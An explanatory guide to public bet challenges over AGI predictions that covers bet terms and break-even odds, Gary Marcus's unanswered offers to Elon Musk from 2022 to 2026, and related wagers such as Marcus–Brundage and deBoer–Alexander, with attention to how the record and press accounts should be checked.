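# Unaccepted bet challenges over AGI dates: how to judge what was offered, what a refusal shows and how the press reports it

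## What a bet challenge is and why predictions of AGI attract them

On August 31, 2026, Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, wrote on X that AI would be able to do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Two days later, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that he had offered Musk a $1 million bet against the prediction and that Musk had not responded.

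A bet challenge is a doubter's public offer to bet against a named person or anyone who holds a stated view. Here the view concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, though the people in these disputes define it in different ways. Forecasters often ignore or decline these challenges, and reporters and readers then have to decide what, if anything, the lack of a bet shows.

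### The parts of a bet

The parts of a bet challenge are easiest to see in one that somebody accepted. In December 2024 Marcus, a well-known sceptic of current AI methods, made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI that October and expected fast progress. They published the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*

| Part | What it is | In the Marcus–Brundage bet |
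|---|---|---|
| Claim | The statement the two sides disagree about | AI systems will be able to do at least 8 of 10 listed tasks |
| Deadline | The date by which the claim has to come true | The end of 2027 |
| Stake | What a party loses if the bet goes against them | $2,000 for Marcus and $20,000 for Brundage, payable to a charity of the winner's choice |
| Odds | The ratio between the two stakes | 10 to 1 |
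| Resolution criteria | The written conditions that decide who has won | The ten task descriptions, with guidance on cost and on how far a system may be tailored to one task |
| Adjudicator | Whoever applies the criteria | A panel of judges whom both men accept |

Most of the work is in writing the criteria. The ten tasks range from following the plot of an unfamiliar film, through writing legal briefs without invented cases, to making Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries. The two men left out physical tasks, such as cooking in a strange kitchen, because they did not want the result to depend on robot hardware. They also ruled out using ten entirely separate systems, one per task, and suggested a budget of about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort for each task. They later had to amend the task of translating "arbitrary" mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can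 check. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns, they narrowed it to proofs that rest on material already in formal libraries, or that require only a limited amount of further reading, and set the pass mark at 20 out of 20. They left the judges to decide what counts as a "Pulitzer-caliber" book.

A bet also needs a judge because a loser can stop answering. The writer Sam Harris had a bet with Musk in 2020 about the number of Covid cases. According to Harris, whose account appears in Fortune (2025), he waited until US health authorities had reported 35,000 deaths, then texted Musk to ask whether 35,000 deaths plus 600,000 cases came to more than 35,000 cases, and got no reply.

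Some bettors have a third party run the bet. The best-established one for questions that take years to resolve is probably Long Bets, which the Long Now Foundation runs. It reviews the terms, resolves disagreements and holds the money until the end, as the blogger jefftk explains in *Long Term Bets*. But both parties must put up the same amount, at least $200 each, according to jefftk's *Long Bets by Confidence Level* (2019). Marcus and Brundage therefore could not have registered their bet there at ten to one.

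### The break-even rule

Odds matter because they fix how sure a person has to be before a bet is worth taking. Suppose someone risks a stake S to win an amount W, and thinks the chance of winning is p. On average they gain pW from the cases where they win and lose (1 − p)S from the cases where they don't. The bet is worth taking when the gain is larger than the loss, which works out as:

p > S / (S + W)

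The right-hand side is the break-even probability. Philosophers know it as the betting quotient, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* defines it in the same way, as the amount lost divided by all the money in the wager. (In that article "stake" means the whole pot, not one party's share of it.)

At even money S and W are equal, so the break-even probability is 50%. At ten to one it depends on the side. Brundage risks $20,000 to win $2,000, so he needs to be more than about 91% sure (20,000/22,000) that AI will pass. Marcus risks $2,000 to win $20,000, so he needs to be only about 9% sure that it won't. If Brundage puts the chance that AI passes at 95%, he can expect to gain $900 on average. If he puts it at 85%, which most people would still call confident, he can expect to lose $1,300 and should refuse the bet.

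The rule gives only a bound on what someone believes. When Marcus accepts at 9%, it follows only that he rates his chances above 9%, and his estimate could be 15% or 99%. The two men rightly added a note warning against reading the long odds as a sign of doubt on his part, presumably because some readers had done so or might.

The rule also assumes that bettors care only about the money in the wager and value every dollar equally, which is often untrue of real bettors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a person can always refuse to bet, and may for various reasons accept bets that do not match their degree of belief. Marcus and Brundage are a mild example. Each promised to donate his own sum whoever won, so only the choice of charity depended on the result. Their stated aim was to contribute to public discussion.

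### Why AGI dates invite challenges

Predictions of AGI often name a year that can serve as a bet's deadline, whereas vague optimism about technology gives a doubter nothing to bet on. Musk has named several years: in 2022 he expected AGI by 2029, in April 2024 he guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025, and in 2026 he predicted superhuman performance at everything digital by the end of 2027.

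The people who name these years also tend to have a financial stake in them. In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) accused Musk of having misled the public about how far AI still had to go. Four years later Marcus was blunter, writing that Musk's errors are always in the direction that raises his stock price. This is a charge about motive, and an honest optimist would also name dates that turn out to be too early. But a doubter who suspects that a forecaster profits from an early date will naturally want the forecaster to lose something if the date is wrong, which explains the appeal of a wager.

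The term "AGI" is so loose that a forecaster can declare victory early or explain away a miss. A bet forces both sides to write down what they mean, which is a large part of its attraction for sceptics. In *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider* (2022), Marcus told Musk that the term was too vague to serve either of them in a bet. He proposed defining it as a flexible and general intelligence at least about as resourceful and reliable as a human one. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind who helped to coin the term, said he was happy with that definition, but it did not settle much. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, discussing the offer on Astral Codex Ten, joked that AGI debates traditionally invent a new definition every time. By August 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, was saying that AGI had already arrived, according to a report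 in The Verge logged by AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). The lack of an agreed definition also makes a bet hard to draw up, and gives anyone who would rather not take it a respectable reason to hesitate.

Finally, missing the date has few consequences for the forecaster. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), the AI Forecast Ledger website's scorecard of prominent AI predictions, listed five of eleven forecasts as settled in early September 2026. One was a hit, a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and four were misses, including Musk's prediction for the end of 2025. Five forecasts chosen for their prominence are far too few to establish a hit rate, and a poor one would not prove much about AGI anyway. Musk would have had to pay if he had lost a bet, but missing his forecast had no consequences for him, and he posted a new date eight months after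 the old one had passed.

### Where the norm comes from

The idea that confident people should be ready to bet is much older than AI. Immanuel Kant called betting the usual touchstone of whether someone firmly believes what they assert, in a passage of the *Critique of Pure Reason* that the economist Bryan Caplan quoted on Econlib (2011). Kant added that the size of the bet matters, since a man may be persuaded enough to bet one ducat but not ten.

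The modern slogan dates from the 2012 American presidential election. Nate Silver, who wrote the FiveThirtyEight blog at the New York Times, gave Barack Obama a 79% chance of beating Mitt Romney. Joe Scarborough, a former Republican congressman who hosted a morning show on MSNBC, said in a clip that WNYC Studios broadcast that anyone who saw the race as anything but a tossup was an ideologue. On November 1, five days before the vote, Silver wrote to him on Twitter, "If you think it's a toss-up, let's bet." The loser would give $1,000 to the American Red Cross.

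Scarborough neither accepted the bet nor clearly refused it. International Business Times' *Joe Scarborough* reproduces the exchange. Scarborough suggested that both men instead give $1,000 straight away to the victims of Hurricane Sandy. Silver raised the bet to $2,000, and Scarborough answered that they should each donate $2,000. When a follower promised $1,000 if both men gave the same, Scarborough wrote that he was giving now. Silver did not respond, according to HuffPost (2012). Silver told WNYC that Scarborough was "ducking the question".

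Later accounts disagree about whether Scarborough accepted the bet. After Obama won, HuffPost (2012) reported that Scarborough had "lost their election bet" and that a donation had been made to hurricane relief in Silver's name. University of Chicago Magazine's *Silver mettle* reports that Scarborough refused the bet and Silver gave $1,000 to charity. The tweets support the magazine's version better because they contain no acceptance, though "refused" is a little strong, since Scarborough kept proposing a different way to donate the money.

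Scarborough comes off better under the break-even rule than in Silver's account. At even money a person needs a chance above 50% to expect a gain, and Scarborough's whole position was that the chance was about 50%. He could therefore expect to gain roughly nothing, while Silver, at 79%, could expect to gain $580 for every $1,000 staked (counting the other man's donation as winnings). Doubling the stakes did not change that. Odds of two to one would have tested the disagreement properly. If Silver had risked $2,000 against Scarborough's $1,000, Silver could still have expected to gain $370, and a man who really thought the race was a tossup could have expected to gain $500, so refusing that bet would have cast doubt on Scarborough's stated view.

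Margaret Sullivan, the Times's public editor, criticised Silver and not Scarborough. She called the offer a bad idea that gave ammunition to people who wanted to portray Silver as a partisan. Silver told her that it was "half playful and half serious" and that he stood to gain nothing, since the money was for charity. Sullivan's column provoked the economist Alex Tabarrok to write Marginal Revolution's *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (2012). Tabarrok thought she had it backwards. A forecaster who believes his own number should be willing to take either side at the odds it implies, which at the time were between three and four to one. Silver could toss a coin to choose his side, so that he would have no stake in an Obama victory. Tabarrok also proposed that the Times place part of Silver's salary on such a bet, with the side chosen at random and hidden from him until after the election.

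Tabarrok concluded more generally that a bet costs a bullshitter more than it costs an honest person, so "the willingness to bet signals honest belief" and a bet is "a tax on bullshit".

The arithmetic supports him only if the doubter chooses the side and the odds are the ones the forecaster claimed, and his own coin toss breaks the first condition. Suppose a pundit announces 80% while privately believing 50%, and has to back the favourite at four to one, risking $400 to win $100. The bet would be fair if the 80% were sincere, but at a private 50% the pundit expects to lose $150, which is the tax. If a coin decides the side, the pundit is equally likely to get the underdog and expect to gain $150, so the average tax is zero. The coin removes the partisan interest that worried Sullivan, but it also removes the penalty for insincerity. In a challenge over AGI, the doubter normally does choose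 the side, by betting against the date. Whether the odds match the forecaster's claim depends on the offer.

Caplan extended Tabarrok's claim about people who bet to people who don't, writing on Econlib (2016) that he had come to see them as "knaves". A commenter objected that someone can be confident and still dislike risk. Tyler Cowen, Tabarrok's co-author on the Marginal Revolution blog, worried that a duty to bet would become "a tax upon ideas", and suggested that a commentator's investments are the real bets. Caplan replied on Econlib that the duty falls only on people who think out loud and then won't back down under constructive criticism, and that a portfolio covers a narrow range of questions bundled together. His point about portfolios seems right for AGI. Musk has an enormous fortune in companies that build AI, but those companies could do well without AGI by 2027, or fail even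 if it arrives by then.

Silver's bet was also very easy to settle, because everyone agreed on what winning the presidency meant, the answer was due in five days, and no judges were needed. An AGI bet may run for years, and people disagree about what "AGI" means. Anyone judging one should start with the record, because accounts change in retelling, as they did with Scarborough. The record should establish exactly what the forecaster predicted, what the challenger offered, and whether the forecaster stayed silent, refused, proposed other terms or promised something different. The next questions are whether anybody could have accepted the offer as it stood and, if so, what accepting was worth to this particular forecaster, at those odds and with that much money. Only then does it make sense to ask whether silence or refusal counts against the forecaster's sincerity. Who would have won is a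 separate question, and the answer may embarrass the challenger. The last question is what the public challenge did for the challenger and for the press that reported it.

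## Establishing the record: Marcus's offers to Musk, 2022 to 2026

Marcus has challenged Musk in three rounds, in 2022, 2024 and 2026, and he repeated the second offer once before making the third. Each round concerned a different prediction, and the sums, tests and deadlines also changed. The rounds are easy to confuse. In September 2026 Marcus himself wrote that "both times" he had offered to bet Musk a million dollars. A reader who saw only that post would not know that he had offered $100,000 in 2022, against a different date.

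The safest way to reconstruct a challenge is to work from pages written at the time. This means copying out the forecaster's own words before reading anyone's account of them, then copying out the challenger's offer, with a date for each. Authors can edit web pages later, so an early reprint is worth looking for. Because the challenger is often the only person to report that no answer came, every statement about the response needs its source beside it.

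### 2022: AGI by 2029

Musk made the first prediction in a tweet to Jack Dorsey, a co-founder of Twitter. *Why is Elon Musk too chicken to take a measly $500K bet* (The Next Web, 2022) quotes him as writing that 2029 "feels like a pivotal year" and "I'd be surprised if we don't have AGI by then." He did not define AGI in the tweet.

Retellings made Musk's statement sound slightly more certain. Marcus wrote in his reply that Musk "expected" AGI by 2029, and Wadhwa and Marcus wrote in Fortune that Musk thought it would most likely be here by that year. Both versions are fair, since someone who would be surprised not to see AGI by then does expect it. But Musk gave no number, and a person might use the word "surprised" whether they thought AGI was 70% likely or 95% likely. Anyone who wants to work out which odds Musk should have accepted has to assume a probability.

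Marcus replied in an open letter on his Substack blog, where he wrote that Musk had made the prediction "yesterday". Wadhwa and Marcus, writing on Friday, June 3, dated the letter to that Tuesday, so the letter appeared on May 31 and the tweet on May 30. Marcus also wrote in the letter that he had already offered Musk a bet and heard nothing. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, had suggested that they use Long Bets.

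Four of the letter's five points are reasons for doubt: Musk's poor record on self-driving cars, the rare situations that defeat systems trained on masses of everyday data, the breadth of intelligence, and the lack of any good method for building complex cognitive systems. These arguments belong in the record because they show how sure Marcus was, and in 2022 he was less sure than the word "challenge" suggests. He wrote that seven years "might well not be enough", and that he did not consider the problem of rare situations unsolvable. He gave an absolute guarantee only that Musk would not ship fully self-driving cars that year or the next.

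The fifth point contains the terms. Marcus repeated the human-level definition of AGI that he had given on Twitter, and then turned it into something that people could test. He adapted a list that he and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, had just written for someone working with the forecasting website Metaculus. The list has five tasks, starting with what most people find easiest and ending with what takes real expertise. Marcus predicted that in 2029 AI would still be unable to:

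1. watch a film and give an accurate account of it, including who the characters are and what drives them;
2. read a novel and reliably answer questions about its plot and characters, including questions that go beyond the literal text;
3. work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen;
4. reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language specification, or by talking to a non-expert, without just gluing existing libraries together;
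5. turn arbitrary published proofs, written in ordinary mathematical prose, into a symbolic form that a computer can verify.

Musk would win if he "or anyone else" managed at least three of these in 2029, and Marcus would win otherwise. The outcome therefore didn't depend only on Musk's own companies, and he could have won even if no robot had learned to cook.

Marcus wrote "Deal? How about $100,000?" and asked Musk to get in touch to agree on ground rules. The letter was more than a taunt because it included a test and a sum, but a plain "yes" from Musk would only have started a negotiation.

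Wadhwa soon matched Marcus's $100,000, and VentureBeat's *Elon Musk weighed in on artificial general intelligence* (2022) reported that several other people on Twitter had offered to do the same, for a total of $500,000. That means five backers if everyone matched in full, but the accounts from that week name only Marcus and Wadhwa, and none mentions a deposit. Calling this "a $500,000 bet" is generous, since the offers were public pledges. Nobody explained whether Musk would have bet against one pool or against each backer separately.

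Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of Long Bets, offered Marcus on Twitter all the help he needed to place the bet there. Wadhwa and Marcus added that it would appear alongside a related bet between the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. Using Long Bets would have settled the odds, the judging and the holding of the money. It would also have changed what the winner got, since the site describes its bets as having philanthropic money at stake, according to VentureBeat, whereas Marcus had joked in his letter about taking Musk's money. Marcus welcomed Kelly's offer but did not rewrite the letter to make Long Bets a condition.

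Musk could also have responded without betting. The World Summit AI conference offered to host a debate, and Marcus told VentureBeat that a public debate would be great "with or without cash on the line". According to the same article, Marcus was not surprised that he had heard nothing from Musk.

On June 3, Wadhwa and Marcus reported that they had not heard from Musk. On June 7, Marcus added a note to his letter saying that there was still no response, despite extensive news coverage. The writer at The Next Web found it "virtually impossible to imagine" that Musk had not heard about the bet. That is only a guess, though a reasonable one, and none of the three press articles from that week mentions asking Musk or his companies for comment.

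### The rule Marcus added in June 2024

The letter now sets a stricter rule than the one Musk could have read in 2022. In June 2024 Marcus added that a single system must do the three tasks, writing that three separate systems "would obviously not count as general". To his credit, he put the addition in italics and labeled it as a later clarification. The copy of the terms that The Next Web printed on June 3, 2022 confirms that the addition was not in the original. Without the label, that copy would have been the only safeguard against the change going unnoticed.

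Whether this merely clarified the bet is debatable. Marcus had always justified the threshold of three by the word "general" in AGI, and unrelated programs for watching films, writing code and translating proofs would be a poor example of general intelligence. But each of the five predictions is about what "AI" will be unable to do, which most readers would take to mean the technology as a whole, and the winning condition refers to whoever beats the tasks, without mentioning systems. Both readings fit the 2022 text, and the stricter one helps Marcus, so anyone scoring the bet should score it under both.

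The letter has no expiry date, and the edit also suggests that Marcus still regarded the offer as open two years later, since he would have had little reason to revise the terms of a lapsed offer.

### 2024: smarter than any one human by the end of 2025

In April 2024, during an X Space (a live audio conversation on X, formerly Twitter), Musk said his "guess" was that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year". The words "guess", "probably" and "around" make this statement much more tentative than most summaries of it. He based it mainly on hardware, saying that the computing power dedicated to AI was growing at least tenfold every year, and possibly every six to nine months. He also cited many software breakthroughs.

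Musk also predicted that the total "sentient compute" of AI would probably exceed that of all humans in five years. Marcus left this prediction out of the bet because he did not understand it, so it would be wrong to report that he bet against everything Musk said that day.

Marcus first disputed the claim on X. A day after Musk spoke, he put the challenge in a second open letter, *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*. Marcus had offered $1 million, and Damion Hankejh, an investor and the head of ingk.com, had offered "moments later" to raise it to $10 million. Marcus closes the letter by asking Musk whether he will take the bet. The letter is much shorter than the 2022 one and has no list of tasks or pass mark.

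Marcus changed Musk's claim slightly when he turned it into a bet. Musk had said "around" the end of 2025, and Marcus used "by" the end of 2025. If the AI had arrived in February 2026, Musk's guess would have been about right, but he would have lost the bet. Marcus also put the claim in terms of AGI, a word Musk does not use in the passage Marcus quoted.

A few days later Marcus explained what he took the claim to mean, "if I understand it correctly". He read it together with a similar, slightly clearer statement Musk had made on Joe Rogan's podcast in March, and concluded that Musk meant AI would be able to do any intellectual work that any human can do. On that reading, he and Hankejh could win with a single piece of intellectual work that the best humans can do and AI cannot. He thought there were hundreds of such things, maybe millions.

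Musk's words on the X Space can also be read as a weaker claim, that a system would beat each person overall while a few specialists still beat it in their own fields. People call some polymaths the smartest person in the room even though no polymath is better than everyone at everything. The two readings set very different standards, and since Musk never replied, nobody settled which one applied.

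Marcus then listed fourteen things that he doubted AI would do by the end of 2025. He conceded that it might manage some of them in time, "but all of them?" Eleven are things ordinary people do, such as learning a new video game within hours or writing an obituary without inventing facts, and three take great skill, such as writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay. Half of the fourteen need a body or a vehicle: driving in unfamiliar places, driving off-road, mountain biking, cleaning strangers' homes, making breakfast in their kitchens, babysitting and caring for the elderly. These fit poorly with his reading of the claim as one about intellectual work. But he gave the list as examples, and he never wrote that Musk had to agree to it.

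By this point Marcus was much more confident of winning than he had been in 2022. He called Musk's claim "almost certain to be untrue" and wrote that if he were Musk, he wouldn't take the bet either.

Marcus had heard nothing from Musk. According to Marcus, the Wall Street Journal had asked "Musk's people" about the bet and got no reply. This enquiry is the best evidence in any of the rounds that somebody put the challenge directly to Musk's side, so a reporter relying on it should check the newspaper's own account. One of Marcus's readers had set up a prediction market on whether Musk would accept. Marcus wrote that 93%, himself included, thought Musk would not, but the figure on a prediction market is normally a probability implied by the trading, not a share of the people.

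### The repeat in October 2024

In October, at the Future Investment Initiative, an annual conference in Riyadh, Musk said he thought AI would be able to do "anything that any human can do", possibly "within the next year ...". Marcus responded in a blog post on October 30: "My offer to bet him a million dollars on this nonsense stands." Mind Matters' *AI analyst Gary Marcus calls out Elon Musk on AI hokum* quotes the post at length.

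It is hard to say what Marcus was offering. The April offer ran to the end of 2025, but the "next year or two" in Musk's new claim could extend to October 2026. The new claim also covered anything a human can do, which, read literally, includes plumbing and childcare. If Musk had accepted, they would first have had to agree on which of his predictions he was defending. Marcus mentioned only his own million in that sentence, so it is also unclear whether Hankejh's $10 million was still available. Since Marcus referred to an existing offer and set no new terms, it seems best to count this as a repeat of the April round.

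### 2026: anything digital by the end of 2027

Musk's third claim is the easiest to document, because Marcus reproduced the post with its time stamp, 1:54 a.m. on August 31, 2026. In a reply to Guillermo Rauch, who runs the software company Vercel, Musk wrote that AI would reach "a superhuman level" at everything digital by the end of the following year, without the hedges of 2024. By digital he meant anything that does not involve "shaping atoms".

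The post itself is worth finding because a bet drafted from a news report of the same day would have been on a different claim. The headline of Free Press Journal's *AI Will Do Anything Digital At A Superhuman Level By 2027-End* (2026) has the claim right, but the article paraphrases it as AI matching or exceeding human ability in nearly every category of digital work. That is weaker, since a system could match humans without being superhuman, and "nearly every" allows exceptions. The article also credits Musk with a list of fields, including legal work, accounting and customer support, that is not in the post Marcus reproduced. The body of the article attributes the list to a summary of the exchange that was circulating on X, but the summary at the top omits this caveat.

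Marcus's own article can also mislead a hurried reader. He opened it by quoting Musk's words from April 2024 as if they were the new prediction, and revealed the joke only afterwards. His point was that Musk had just moved the date from 2025 to 2027.

The two predictions are close only if one accepts Marcus's strict reading of the earlier one. The 2026 claim explicitly excludes physical work and requires superhuman performance at every digital task, which "smarter than any one human" does not obviously require.

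The evidence for the 2026 offer is a single sentence in brackets. Marcus wrote that he seriously doubted the new prediction too, then added that both times he had offered to bet Musk a million dollars and that "neither time did he respond". In context, "both times" almost certainly means April 2024 and August 2026, the dates of the two predictions he was comparing. He linked to the 2024 letter but did not link to the 2026 offer or reproduce it, and no separate copy appears to have surfaced. Perhaps he made it in a reply on X, as he had in 2024. Its wording, its exact date and any terms beyond the sum are unknown.

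He published the article on September 2, so for the 2026 offer, "Neither time did he respond" means only that Musk had not responded within three days. If the offer was one of the 553 replies that Musk's post had drawn by then, Musk may well never have seen it.

No later answer from Musk has come to light, but he kept making predictions. *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028* (Mehta, 2026) reports that later in September, after the AI researcher François Chollet had argued that science would depend more and more on computing, Musk suggested that AI could outperform humans in all fields by the end of 2027 or 2028. If the paraphrase is accurate, Musk had extended his deadline by up to a year within a month of the original post, and had perhaps stopped limiting the claim to digital work. Treating this as the claim that Marcus offered to bet on would be unfair to both men.

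### What rests on Marcus's word alone

Marcus is the best source on what he offered in 2022 and April 2024, because he made those offers in public and his letters preserve them. For 2026, he is an interested party describing an offer he made elsewhere. There is no particular reason to disbelieve him, since he had made such offers twice before and Musk could easily have contradicted him. Still, an accurate news story would attribute the claim to him, as in "Marcus says he offered Musk $1 million".

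People other than Marcus recorded much of the 2022 round as it happened. The Next Web printed Musk's tweet and Marcus's terms, and VentureBeat quoted Kelly and reported the $500,000. There are fewer independent sources for April 2024. Musk spoke in public, so anyone with a recording can check the quotation, but the accounts of Hankejh's offer, the Wall Street Journal's enquiry and the prediction market all come from Marcus.

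Musk's silence is harder to document, because a missing reply leaves nothing to cite. Marcus has said three times that he had heard nothing: on June 7, 2022, about a week after the first letter; in April 2024, a few days after the second; and on September 2, 2026. Each statement covers only the time up to its own date, though the 2026 one also covers the 2024 offer. Musk has so many followers that a public reply after any of those dates would probably have made news, but a private one would be known only to the two men.

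### Terms that nobody fixed

The two sides never agreed on odds in any round. Even money is the natural assumption when someone offers to "bet a million dollars", and Long Bets would have required it in 2022, but any calculation of what Musk stood to gain depends on that assumption. It is also unclear who would have contributed how much of the larger sums. Hankejh may have meant to put up the whole $10 million or only to add to Marcus's $1 million to reach that total.

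No round had a judge. The 2022 tasks badly need one, because success depends largely on how words such as "competent", "reliably" and "accurately" are interpreted. Two fair-minded people could watch the same robot make an omelette and disagree about whether it was a competent cook. The 2024 claim needed a judge even more, because the parties had not agreed on what "smarter" meant.

No one arranged escrow either, in which a third party holds both stakes until the result is known. Kelly's offer would have provided it in 2022 if both men had accepted. Nobody seems to have raised escrow in 2024 or 2026.

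Marcus did get a bet with Brundage, and it shows how many terms get settled once the other side answers. They allowed their judges to consult anyone they liked and to take months to decide. A task can count as feasible even if nobody has built a system for it, for instance because there is no money in it. The judges may also decide how general a successful system is, a point Marcus had settled on his own in the May 2022 letter. Marcus and Brundage wrote that they drew their tasks from bets Marcus had proposed in 2023 and 2024, but the film and proof tasks were already in that letter, so "2023" is probably a slip.

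Those ten Brundage tasks do not belong among the terms of the third offer, because Marcus did not write that he had proposed them to Musk. He mentioned them in his September 2026 article as evidence of how far AI still had to go. They would have suited a bet on Musk's latest claim fairly well, because they included no physical tasks and had the same deadline, the end of 2027.

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
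|---|---|---|---|
| Musk's claim | He would be surprised not to see AGI by 2029 | AI smarter than any one human, "probably around" the end of 2025 | AI superhuman at anything digital by the end of 2027 |
| Marcus's offer | $100,000 on May 31 | $1 million in April; repeated on October 30 | $1 million, some time between August 31 and September 2 |
| Money from others | Pledges that brought the total to $500,000 | Hankejh's offer to raise the bet to $10 million | None known |
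| Test | Three of five tasks in 2029; since June 2024, by a single system | None agreed; Marcus read the claim as covering all intellectual work | Unknown |
| Odds, judge, escrow | Never fixed; Kelly offered Long Bets | Never fixed | Never fixed |
| Musk's response | None by June 7, according to Marcus | None to Marcus or the Wall Street Journal, according to Marcus | None by September 2, according to Marcus |
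| Evidence for the offer | Marcus's letter and press reports from that week | Marcus's letter and his follow-up post | One sentence by Marcus |

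## Classifying the response: silence, refusal, counter-offer or a different promise

A challenge that doesn't lead to a bet wasn't necessarily ducked, because the other person may never have seen it. Nobody has established that Musk saw any of Marcus's offers. Other people have answered their challengers, with responses ranging from a plain no to something close to a yes.

To classify a response, a judge has to find out whether the person saw the offer, whether they replied, and what they proposed instead. A reply usually settles whether they saw it, so that question is only difficult when there is no reply. These are the responses that fall short of acceptance:

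| Response | What the record has to contain | What people mistake it for |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | A public offer, and no public reply by a stated date | A refusal |
| Refusal | A reply that turns the offer down, with the reason if the person gave one | An admission of doubt |
| Counter-offer | A reply that proposes another deadline, stake, odds or set of criteria | An acceptance or a refusal, depending on the reader's sympathies |
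| Different promise | A reply in which the person undertakes to do something other than bet | An acceptance |

The categories can overlap. Someone can turn down one bet and propose another in the same sentence, and a fair report then includes both the refusal and the counter-offer.

### What an acceptance looks like

In August 2026 two groups of people agreed on X to bet on whether US real GDP per person would grow by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms and lists each party's stake. The philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000 on fast growth, and Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $25,000 each. The economist Benjamin Moll staked $40,000 against it, and Andrew Ho staked $200,000. The totals are $60,000 against $240,000, or odds of four to one, so the fast-growth side needs only a 20% chance of winning to break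 even. The terms measure growth from the previous peak, so a rebound from a deep recession wouldn't count.

This is clearly a bet, whatever tone anyone took. The two sides took two days to agree, which is quick. Caplan writes in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* that he and Karnofsky spent about a month working out the terms of theirs. Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, suspects that AI will change the world economy dramatically but can't say whether for good or ill. Caplan expects the change to take decades, as it did with electricity. He calls this description of their disagreement "vague poetry" and then gives the literal wording, under which Karnofsky can win $5,000 if certain things happen by the end of 2044.

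After two weeks, Caplan and Karnofsky had not agreed to bet, and an observer might have concluded that one of them was stalling. Silence calls for the same caution, so a report of it should always give the date when somebody last checked.

It should also give any evidence that the person knew of the offer. A reply to another post in the same thread, a comment from a spokesperson, or a private message that the challenger can produce would be good evidence. A large following and plenty of press coverage are weaker evidence, because they make it likely that someone in the person's circle heard about the offer but can't show that the person considered the terms.

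### Freddie deBoer and Scott Alexander

In February 2026 the writer Freddie deBoer, who thinks people greatly exaggerate what AI will do, offered Scott Alexander a $5,000 bet that the American economy would stay "normal" until February 14, 2029. He defined "normal" with 17 conditions on employment, growth, prices, profits, wages and inequality, and he would lose if any one of them failed. In a passage the economist Arnold Kling quotes in *AI and the Economy*, deBoer wrote that he chose economic statistics because terms like AGI and "the Singularity" have no scientific definition and so let people move the goalposts endlessly.

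*People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off*, a Substack post from that month, quotes Alexander's reply to him: "My median for AGI is more like early 2030s". Alexander added that effects this profound on the economy might take a few more years, then wrote, "If you want to make the same bet for 2036, I'm game."

Accounts conflict on whether deBoer and Alexander had a bet. The Substack post reports that Alexander accepted the wager on condition that the period was longer. TBPN's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), a summary of an interview that deBoer gave on February 18, is inconsistent. It states near the top that he "made a wager" with Alexander, but later reports that Alexander "balked" and proposed ten years, and it ends by calling the bet unsettled. Kling's subtitle refers to deBoer winning "his bet", though the passage Kling quotes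 is only an offer.

The most careful wording is in Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?*, a play-money forecasting market. It reproduces all 17 conditions, and traders are asked to suppose that the two men "did agree under those original conditions." The wording is probably careful because traders needed to know exactly what they were betting on.

The TBPN summary is the weakest of these sources. It includes only one of the 17 conditions, that unemployment must not exceed 18%. It also attributes to deBoer the claim that unemployment reached 15% in the 2008 financial crisis, when the American rate peaked at about 10%. In a comment under Kling's article, deBoer dates the 15% to "just 5 years ago", which points to the pandemic. A summary with this sort of mistake shouldn't be used to settle whether a bet exists, particularly when Alexander's own words are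 available.

Those words are a counter-offer. In the English contract case *Hyde v Wrench* (1840), Wrench offered to sell a farm for £1,000. Hyde offered £950, Wrench refused, and Hyde then tried to accept the original £1,000. The court held that there was no contract, because Hyde's lower bid had rejected the first offer and ended it. Bets between bloggers don't follow contract law, and deBoer was free to leave his offer open for as long as he liked. But the reasoning still applies, because someone who agrees to different terms has not accepted the original offer, and the new terms need their own answer.

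The change of date was also large. Kling gave deBoer about a 60% chance of winning over three years, but expected many or all of deBoer's benchmarks to fall within six or eight. On that view, moving the deadline to 2036 turns a bet that slightly favours deBoer into one he will probably lose.

Some of that shift has nothing to do with AI. One of deBoer's conditions is that real GDP must not end up more than 35% above its February 2026 level. Exceeding that limit within three years would take an astonishing boom, but over ten years it would take growth of only a little more than 3% a year, which is brisk by recent American standards. If "the same bet for 2036" meant the same numbers, deBoer would have been foolish to accept it. Alexander may well have been happy to adjust them, since his reply reads like an opening bid, but the two men would have had to go through the list of conditions again.

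### Whether the longer date was a retreat

DeBoer took the request for more time as proof of bad faith. According to TBPN, he called it motte-and-bailey rhetoric, which means making a bold claim and then retreating to one that is easier to defend when challenged. "If you really believe these things, 18% unemployment is not an extravagant figure," he said.

The charge of retreating is fair only if Alexander made the bold claim himself. The TBPN summary attributes that claim, that half of all jobs would disappear within a couple of years, to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. If Amodei names an early date and Alexander a later one, they disagree with each other, and neither has retreated.

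DeBoer had a reason for picking Alexander, who had helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes humans within a few years. But Alexander had not fully endorsed its dates. In *My AI Opinions*, published in June 2026, he notes that when the scenario appeared, he said his own timelines were a bit longer than the typical group member's. He also cites an earlier remark that there was only about a 20% chance of things going that fast. The June article came out after the exchange with deBoer, so on its own it is poor evidence of what Alexander believed in February. The earlier statements it cites are better evidence, and are worth checking before pressing deBoer's charge.

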